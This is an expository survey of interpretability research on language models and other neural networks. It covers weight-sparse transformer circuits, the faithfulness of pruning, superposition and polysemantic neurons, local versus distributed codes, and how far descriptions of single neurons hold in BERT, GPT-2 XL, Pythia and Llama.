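The model still closes strings correctly when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its mean. This is limited evidence, because the pruning program chose the nodes for this property. The opposite test is more informative. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the nodes in their circuits, performance on the tasks fell severely, which shows that the rest of the model cannot fully compensate for their loss.

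Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions of individual nodes by activation patching, but they didn't use patching to find the circuits, because it misses whatever the two inputs in a pair share. In another task, for example, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a string or a set. Both inputs in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the nodes that carry the name, but mean ablation removes them. Resampled ablation would be a stricter test, and they say that their early circuits had much more trouble passing it.

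All these tests used inputs written for the task, so the nodes could have had other functions in ordinary code. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at activations across the whole training distribution and found that only some of the nodes kept a single meaning. Their best example is the attention head's output to channel 83, which is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. The task could not have shown the near-zero values outside strings, because its inputs always end inside one. The evidence is sample text from different parts of the activation range, and the paper calls the example "cherrypicked".

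Channel 83 behaves much like the LSTM's quotation unit, except that every position attends to the opening mark. The explanation of the circuit covers only the choice between the two marks. It does not cover how the channel returns to zero after the string ends, even though the opening mark is still in the text.

Researchers can also use a circuit to predict a model's mistakes on new inputs. Gao and colleagues traced how another sparse model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. If this is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the model to treat a simple list as nested, and it should treat a very long nested list as simple because the average falls. The unpruned model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar ability also made the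 mistake on long lists.

### Circuits that the pruning created

Jacob Drori doubts that pruned circuits always show what the full model does. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), he trained sparse models on simple children's stories and pruned them on three tasks, one of which was to choose "he" or "she" after a name. He then ran the pruning program on a nonsense version of this task, in which the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There should have been no circuit for this task, but the program found one that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

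Some nodes also changed meaning when the rest of the model was pruned. One was active for male names in the original model but for female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model. Someone who studied only the pruned model would have misdescribed what the node did in the original.

Drori also found a confound when he pruned a model on sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", in which the next word should be "him" for Leo. The two people in the pruning data always differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. This shortcut fails when both people have the same gender, but the original model chose correctly in 81% of those cases. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that almost always failed on the same-gender sentences.

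As Drori says, these results concern the pruning program rather than sparse training itself. He used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but concedes that mean ablation might have been more faithful. He also didn't examine the string-closing circuit. His findings still make the checks in the unpruned model, such as the one on channel 83, more important than the circuit's small size.

### Smaller circuits at a high cost

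Averaged over 20 hand-made Python tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Drori's sparse models also had smaller circuits on two of his three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

The string-closing circuit is among the tidiest. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and those of the circuit for remembering a variable's type have 100. Gao and colleagues think either would be difficult to trace without a task. In more complex tasks, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

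Sparser models have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but takes a lot of computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built for blocks of numbers without scattered gaps. Gao and colleagues have also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

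One way around this is to connect a sparse model to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. They changed a quote-type channel in the sparse model from its double-quote value towards its single-quote value, then translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. They describe this work as preliminary.

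Another approach limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active at each token keep their activations. A language model described 100 of the neurons from their strongest activations, then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would be active or silent on new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The score was 60.5% for a dense model that predicts text equally well and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, so width alone doesn't explain the improvement. The active examples favoured strong activations, so the score is less informative about weaker ones.

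### When a single weight matters

These transformers have so few connections that a researcher can study the weights one by one. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) investigated which inputs each weight matters for, using ordinary text instead of a chosen task. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text and noted where its predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, each of which predicts whether the weight matters at a given token.

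To test a description, they removed the weight at some tokens and left it in place at others. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $L_{\text{all}}$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_{\text{outside}}$ is the loss with the weight removed only where the description doesn't hold, and $L_{\text{inside}}$ the loss with it removed only where the description does hold. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{outside}} - L_0}{L_{\text{all}} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{inside}} - L_0}{L_{\text{all}} - L_0}$$

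Suppose the loss is 2.000 for the intact model and 2.010 without the weight. If the loss is 2.001 when the weight is used only where the description holds, the recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.009 when the weight is used only where it doesn't hold, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75.

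The inverse is a control for descriptions that succeed only because they are broad. A description that covers a random half of the text will restore about half of the weight's effect, but so will the other half of the text. The recovery and the inverse will then both be about 0.5, which shows that the described tokens matter no more than the rest.

Despite this control, a description that holds for every token gets a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any description that covers more than half of the tokens. A description that covers 40% of them can still score 1 if it includes the 1% where the weight matters. Recovery works like recall, but apart from the coverage limit, the score has no counterpart to precision.

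The inverse also often gives the same information as the recovery. If the losses from removing the weight at different tokens add up, the recovery and the inverse sum to 1. Published examples come close, with 0.94 and 0.07 for one weight and 0.34 and 0.65 for another. The inverse adds information when tokens affect one another through attention. For instance, if restoring the weight at either of two groups of tokens is enough to repair the model, a description of one group has a perfect recovery, but the inverse is also 1 and the score is 0.

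Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each description on the text that suggested it, then on one new sample, and finally on ten new samples. The robust rate in the last column counts only weights whose average score over the ten samples reached 0.75 and was reliably above what an uninformative description would get:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
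| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The sparse code model's rate is about three times that of Pythia-70m, a small general language model, on the original text, and nearly 40 times by the robust measure. Most of the apparent successes in the dense models depended on the particular text used. In Pythia, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample, compared with about 85 to 90% in the sparse models.

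Drori's two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined the two quote neurons. On ordinary Python code, neuron 863 is active for double quotes and neuron 2790 for single quotes, which matches the circuit diagram. They list seven input weights for the pair. The two in the circuit pass, with scores of 0.99 and 0.98. Three others also pass, though one has almost no measurable effect, and the remaining two score 0.34 and 0.00. The descriptions mention quotes in particular places, such as lists, dictionaries and documentation, so different weights may help the neurons recognise quotes in different kinds of code.

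A neuron that responds to numbers shows this division of labour more clearly. The descriptions of its nine input weights include one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. "Detects numbers" is a fair description of the neuron's activation, but it leaves out the separate parts that make up that activation.

A low score can also mean that the descriptions are too limited. One weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from predicting a closing quote while the string is still open. When descriptions could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could use tokens up to eight positions back, the best score was 0.83.

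## Why one unit can respond to several unrelated conditions

Even in a small network, some units respond to several unrelated conditions. These units are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The paper also mentions a well-known neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

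The "bullring" unit turned out to respond to sports fields in general, so a broader description fits it, but it is hard to think of one that covers both dialogue and Korean. The usual explanation for units that respond to such unrelated inputs is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.

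### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features, each as its own pattern of activation:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Features 1 and 2 together, each at strength 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit 1 responds to features 1 and 3, and unit 2 responds to features 2 and 3. Neither unit corresponds to a single feature, but the pair of activations identifies any feature that occurs alone. This fails in the last row, where features 1 and 2, each at strength 0.7, together produce the same activations as feature 3, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

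A later layer can read the features by using each pattern as a set of weights. Feature 1 alone then gives 1 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and 0.7 for feature 3. The 0.7 is interference, a false signal caused by overlap between the patterns. A bias of −0.7 followed by a ReLU removes it and leaves 0.3, 0 and 0. Feature 3 alone gives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.98, which become 0, 0 and 0.28. But if features 1 and 2 occur together at full strength, the results are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, so the strongest signal is for feature 3, which is absent.

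This storage scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each is present in half of the inputs, 57% do.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze an even smaller case, with two features in one unit. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the unit's activation is the first minus the second. A later layer treats a positive activation as the first feature and a negative one as the second. It makes a mistake only when both features are present, because they cancel and appear absent. The expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the unit stored only the first feature and the later layer always took the second to be absent, the error would be $p$. Sharing the unit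 is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is 50 times smaller. Shi and colleagues note that guessing the missing feature's average would be better than guessing zero. Sharing has a lower error than that alternative only when $p$ is below one third.

The later layer needs a nonlinear function such as the ReLU to benefit fully. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear classifier can therefore do poorly on a feature that the network can recover almost perfectly.

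### When training produces superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training leads to such arrangements. Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so they invented the features. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A number is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ units, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

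$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $h$ is the activations of the $m$ units, and $x'$ is the reconstruction. Column $i$ of $W$ is the pattern for feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of biases. The importance of feature $i$, $I_i$, sets how much errors on that feature count towards the loss $L$.

One experiment used 20 features and five units, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the network did the same when features were always present. As features became rarer, it stored more of them by letting their patterns overlap. The less important features overlapped first, starting in pairs with opposite patterns, like the two features sharing one unit above.

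To see exactly when sharing begins, Elhage and colleagues reduced the network to two features and one unit. The weights $[1, 0]$ store only the first feature, $[0, 1]$ only the second, and $[1, -1]$ both. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is present, and let the importances be 1 and $I$. Without the bias, the expected losses are

$$L_{[1,0]} = \frac{I\,p}{3}, \qquad L_{[0,1]} = \frac{p}{3}, \qquad L_{[1,-1]} = \frac{(1+I)\,p^2}{6}$$

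Dropping a feature adds to the loss every time that feature occurs, so the loss grows with $p$, the probability that a feature occurs, while sharing the unit between two features adds to the loss only when both occur, at a rate that grows with $p^2$. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better when $p$ is below 0.18. At that point the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1.

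Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice. They trained ten networks at each combination of importance and rarity, this time with the bias, and found similarly sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a unit and giving it a unit of its own. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reports that his group replicated the main plots. The boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions, so readers can infer little about other networks from their exact position.

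The toy networks also suggest why the meanings of a polysemantic unit seem unrelated. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, and those that often did tended to get separate directions. Korean text and HTTP requests seldom appear in the same passage, so they would be good candidates for sharing a unit. If so, the same conditions may share a unit in networks trained from different seeds, and a unit that recurs across seeds could still be polysemantic.

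### Signs of superposition in small language models

Bricken and colleagues found what looks like the same arrangement in their one-layer transformer. They trained a sparse autoencoder to re-express the activations of its 512 neurons using 4,096 new units, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which that unit is active.

No single neuron picks out Arabic as the new unit does. The unit's pattern includes 27 neurons with weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value. The neuron whose activation correlates best with the unit responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture. When Bricken and colleagues looked at each neuron's 20 strongest examples, they found Arabic only once, in one neuron's list. A search for an Arabic neuron would therefore have failed, although the layer clearly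 carries the information. The result doesn't show how many features the network has, because the researchers chose the number of new units, 4,096, themselves.

Interference also appears in trained transformers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer in which 4,096 possible tokens share 256 residual channels. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token "E" should follow "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only make predictions worse. It probably exists because many tokens share the same channels. The network still does well because other signals usually outweigh it.

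### Rotating a linear layer

A unit can respond to several features even when there is a unit for each of them. Suppose the units in a layer pass on their weighted sums without a ReLU or any other function. Let $h$ be their activations and $V$ the next layer's weights. A rotation $O$ turns all the patterns by the same angle, and $O^T$ turns them back. If one rotates the activations and adjusts the next weights to match, then

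$$(V O^T)(O h) = V h$$

The next layer receives exactly the same numbers as before, for every input. But a rotation by 45 degrees changes what the units respond to:

| | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Each unit tracks one feature before the rotation and responds to both afterwards. A later unit that read feature 1 with weights of 1 and 0 now uses weights of 0.71 and 0.71. It still receives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. The two networks behave identically, so the claim "unit 1 tracks feature 1" reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Shi and colleagues don't count the rotated version as superposition, because the two patterns are still at right angles and don't interfere.

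Elhage and colleagues therefore argue that it makes sense to ask what a single unit means only if something about the network singles out individual units, which they call having a privileged basis. Word embeddings and the residual stream of an ordinary transformer don't have one. The sparse transformers in the previous section do, because rotating their channels would replace each nonzero weight with many. By this argument, it makes sense to ask what the quote-type channel means, but not what a residual stream channel in a dense transformer means.

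An activation function also singles out units, because it acts on each one separately. If two units have sums of 1 and −1, a ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If one rotates the sums by 45 degrees first, they become 1.41 and 0, and the ReLU leaves both unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of the original network's 1 and 0, so adjusting the next weights no longer compensates for the rotation. One can still reorder ReLU units, or multiply a unit's activation by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, as with the rescaling in ARC's network, but neither change mixes one unit with another.

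This is a reason to study single units, but one unit may still represent several things. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features without sharing. When features were common, each neuron handled a single feature. When features were rare enough, neurons handled several, and the network calculated more absolute values than it could have without sharing, with some error.

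In between, the same network contained both kinds of neuron. Neurons that handled the most important features tended to respond to only one feature. Many others had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few more, so their strongest activations nearly all came from one feature and their weaker ones from a mixture. The snow neuron in ResNet-50 shows the same pattern, activating more weakly for dog-like animals. Elhage and colleagues see such resemblances as suggestive, but say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

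### Polysemantic units without superposition

Bricken and colleagues still got polysemantic neurons when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, even though superposition needs several to be active at once. They explain why with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, are each followed by their own token.

If the neuron fires only in context A, the network predicts the next token perfectly in that context and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to both contexts. This result depends on the loss function. With the squared error of the predicted probabilities,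 both versions score 0.5, so training would not favour either.

Polysemantic units can also arise by accident during training. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such units arose from noise in the neurons or from a penalty that encourages sparse activity, rather than from a shortage of units. A polysemantic unit alone therefore does not show that a layer uses superposition.

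### Local and distributed codes

Psychologists and neuroscientists argued about single units long before language models existed. In a local code, each word, face or object has its own unit. In a distributed code, each item is represented by a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. An influential school of psychological modelling, parallel distributed processing (PDP), holds that networks learn distributed codes. According to Gale and colleagues, people believed this so firmly that few checked single units.

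Bowers, Vankov and colleagues argue in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) that distributed codes are often unsuitable for holding several things in memory at once. Suppose four units represent six names, with two active units per name. MONICA activates units 1 and 2, and JOEY activates units 3 and 4. Together they activate all four units, but so do the name on units 1 and 3 and the name on units 2 and 4, so the activations don't show which pair of names the network is holding. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. The University of Bristol's account of the work describes the alternative, in which MONICA and JOEY each have their own unit and there is no ambiguity. Six names then need six units instead of four.

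This argument would explain why the recurrent networks that Bowers and colleagues trained to hold several words at once developed units for particular letters or words. The memory task constantly creates the same ambiguity that makes features 1 and 2 look like feature 3, which seldom mattered in the toy networks because their features were rare. In both cases, sharing units works well only for things that rarely occur together.

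Memory for several items isn't the only cause of selective units, however. The feed-forward networks that Gale and colleagues trained in 2018 saw one pattern at a time, and usually up to 10% of their hidden units were still selective for a class. Changing the data or the training changed the number:

| Change | Number of selective units |
|---|---|
| Fewer training examples | Higher |
| Fewer ones outside the block of ones that a class shares | Higher |
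| Random zeros in the shared block | Lower, reaching none at about 40% zeros |
| One output unit per class instead of a pattern over 50 output units | Much lower |
| Dropout of 20% or 50% | 16 or 21 on average, compared with 18 without dropout |
| Dropout of 70% or 90% | 35 or 74 on average |

The shared block matters because it offers a shortcut to identifying the class. Gale and colleagues had used patterns as outputs because they feared that one output unit per class would induce selective hidden units, but using one unit per class reduced their number. They suggest that a network needs only a few selective units and learns fewer in its hidden layer if the output layer already supplies them.

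Gale and colleagues also suggest that selective units protect against noise. If dropout silences 20% of the units, a code spread over the whole layer loses part of its information every time, while a single selective unit is unaffected 80% of the time, and duplicates can take its place when it is silenced. With ten classes and 74 selective units, there must have been many duplicates. But the effect was clear only at dropout levels that researchers seldom use. They also concede that the layers of a deep network may not receive data with such a shortcut.

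The best-known defence of distributed codes predates these experiments and responds to a 2009 article in which Bowers argued that highly selective neurons in the brain support local codes. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland object that he took too narrow a view of distributed codes, which don't have to spread each item over most of the units. In a sparse distributed code, each item activates a few units and each unit responds to a few items. Most neuroscientists interpret the recordings of selective neurons this way, and the Jennifer Aniston neuron that also fired in response to Lisa Kudrow fits this description.

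Lesions provide another argument against local codes. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023) reports that removing category-specific neurons from a small network that distinguished trees from other things didn't affect its performance. It adds that no patient has been reported to have lost only the ability to recognise one particular face. Neither rules out local codes, because duplicate units could produce the same results.

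Part of the disagreement is about whether a unit has to represent the same thing in every context. Place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, are among the most selective cells known. In a passage that the neural-network researcher Asim Roy quotes in a post for the Lifeboat Foundation, McClelland argues that even these cells follow distributed principles, because the same cell can represent very different places in different environments. Roy thinks this concedes that a single cell can represent a place. Both can be right, because the cell's activity may be enough to identify the place within one environment, but other cells have to indicate which environment the animal is in.

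## How far descriptions of single neurons hold in larger networks

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 458,752 MLP neurons. ARC's largest network in the examples above has 16. Some of the difficulties of testing a claim about one neuron grow slowly with the size of the network, and others grow very fast:

| Network | Neurons | Pairs of neurons | Best correlation expected by chance on 5,000 inputs |
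|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's network | 16 | 120 | 0.02 |
| The LSTM with the number units | 1,300 | 844,350 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 75 million | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 105 billion | 0.07 |

The last column uses the earlier calculation for the best of many unrelated units. Its values hardly rise, so having many candidates is not much of a statistical problem if inputs are plentiful. Silencing the candidates is harder, because testing each neuron in Llama takes 458,752 runs for every input. Testing every pair is infeasible, which matters because larger networks often have several neurons that can replace one another.

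Listing every input to a large language model is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences. Such a model has learned from text on almost every subject, so its neurons may respond to many conditions that nobody has labeled.

### One BERT unit in several collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about descriptions of single neurons in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded the 768 numbers its last layer produces at a marker before each sentence. Together these numbers summarize the sentence, and they call each one a neuron. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, other Wikipedia text, and novels.

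In the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A description of the neuron based on only one of these collections would have been convincing but wrong.

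To check that the patterns were not imaginary, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it:

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest for one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

Random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 numbers, seemed just as meaningful as the neurons. The annotators also found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

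Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences that score highest in almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions, which a linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy, so each collection supplies its own set of similar sentences. Some patterns probably came from the annotators, since one reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

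Some patterns held in all four collections, but a pattern in one was a poor guide to the rest. The researchers sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 27.8% of neuron–word pairs on the Quora questions and for 1.9% on all four collections. That 1.9% is about 13,000 pairs, and chance would produce almost none. But only about 7% of the pairs that showed a steady trend on Quora also showed one on the other three collections.

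This is good evidence against describing a unit from its top examples in a single data set, but weaker evidence about MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues note that coordinates like these have no privileged basis, so one would expect them to mix several meanings, as in the rotated layer described earlier. Top examples can also mislead for MLP neurons. One such neuron in Pythia-70M fires on "prime factors" and many unrelated phrases, but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

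### Written descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text. The researchers scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined the most successful descriptions. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had scores of at least 0.8, and they drew 300 of these at random. For each one, they tested two kinds of error:

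1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them in sentences. If the neuron stayed silent, the description was too broad.
2. The researchers searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. If it didn't, the description was too narrow.

The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the inputs on which the neurons fired. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage above. Both figures come from sentences chosen for the test, so they aren't error rates for ordinary text. The combined F1-score was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons, but the descriptions were still wrong often enough to be risky to rely on.

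A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, described as responding to colours, fired for "violet" and "pink" but not for "magenta".

These descriptions could get high scores because five of the ten test texts contained the neuron's strongest activations and only five were random. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts does is

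$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

The mistake will go unnoticed more than 99% of the time. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1-score, so it didn't help in choosing between them. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that this way of sampling fails their tests with altered labels, while ordinary correlation passes.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the neurons as described. In an illustrative example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but one neuron's activation is replaced with its activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. The actual tests included converting units, comparing years, choosing a verb's tense and naming capitals. They intervened on growing shares of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose descriptions seemed to fit the concept best.

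On most tasks, neurons chosen by their written descriptions had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, though neurons for numbers had somewhat more. Changing a single neuron did not have the expected effect on any task tested. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects than those chosen by description or at random. In the first layer, the top 20% by this correlation accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The model evidently used some neurons for these concepts, but the written descriptions were a poor way to find them.

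A neuron can also fail this test when a description such as "responds to years" is accurate. If it responds equally to every year, it would have the same activation for 2000 and 2023, so copying that activation from one input to the other would change nothing. The test could reveal the neuron's role only if the other input contained no year.

Huang and colleagues think ordinary language is part of the problem. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to", and the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks are included. They suggest using a programming language instead. The Python descriptions of single weights in the previous experiments on sparse transformers avoid this ambiguity, though they can still be wrong.

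### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues found better evidence for single neurons in the same year. They searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using classifiers limited to a few neurons. Some of the clearest results were context neurons, which are active throughout a particular kind of text. They found one for French, one for the programming language Go and one for documents from the US patent office.

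The search averaged activations over whole passages, so the researchers then recorded the French neuron on every token to rule out that it responded only to French nouns. They also compared the same token in different contexts. The word "return" is a command in many programming languages, but one neuron in Pythia-1B was active on it only in Go. Since the token is the same in each language, the neuron must be using the surrounding context.

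Another control compared single neurons with random combinations of neurons. For 21 compound words, such as "social security", the best single neurons did better than the best of an equal number of random combinations. This is the opposite of the result for BERT's final coordinates, and is what we would expect if an activation function gives each neuron its own role. The neurons were still highly polysemantic. Three of them together separated "social security" almost perfectly from other token pairs containing one of its words, but each also fired on many unrelated phrases.

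Silencing the context neurons made the model worse at predicting text in their own context and had almost no effect elsewhere. The size of the effect depended strongly on the model:

| Model | MLP neurons | Rise in loss on French text after silencing one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | About 12,000 | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | About 524,000 | 0.2% |

A larger model could have other neurons that do the same job as a neuron in a smaller model, or it could divide that job among several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues expect such division. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. Other conditions seem to get their own neuron only in larger models. Size therefore doesn't consistently make single neurons easier or harder to describe.

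The controls also don't prove that the French neuron has only one meaning. It also fires on French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire in comments, so these neurons don't exactly match the categories a person would use. Rare conditions are even harder to rule out. One neuron identified titles of scientific papers with an F1-score above 0.95 on a labelled test set, but by raw count, titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were rare among the test set's negative examples. A slightly broader description was enough to cover both, but an unrelated condition that occurs once in a billion tokens could go undetected.

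### Small groups of neurons in Llama

Results like those for BERT and GPT-2 XL led many researchers to abandon single neurons for features, the larger set of units that a sparse autoencoder learns. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the comparison between features and neurons had been unfair.

Earlier studies had usually compared sparse-autoencoder features with the MLP's outputs, the numbers it adds to the residual stream. These outputs are weighted sums of the neurons' activations and have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations, in Llama 3.1 8B, and needed circuits about 100 times smaller. They tested these circuits on subject–verb agreement, using 300 sentence pairs to find the neurons and 40 new pairs to test them for each of four templates. As in the LSTM experiments, some sentences have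 another noun between the subject and the verb.

They ranked the neurons by comparing the two sentences in each pair, which differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and multiplying the change in each neuron's activation by a gradient. Ordinary gradients can be unreliable in deep networks, so they used RelP, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for the sentence being processed. RelP takes one backward pass, while their version of Integrated Gradients takes ten.

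Let $m$ be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{only circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{without circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where the subscripts say which MLP neurons keep their normal activations. The others are set to their means. If $m$ is 4 with all neurons, 0 with none, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without it, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. The ideal values are 1 and 0.

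About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly ideal scores. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. A neuron included at two positions in a sentence counts twice, so the 200 are less than 0.05% of the model's MLP neurons.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a faithfulness score can favour a worse circuit over a better one that the same search has already found. Those experiments used other search methods and tasks, so they don't overturn the agreement result, but they are a reason to test a circuit on new inputs as well as comparing scores.

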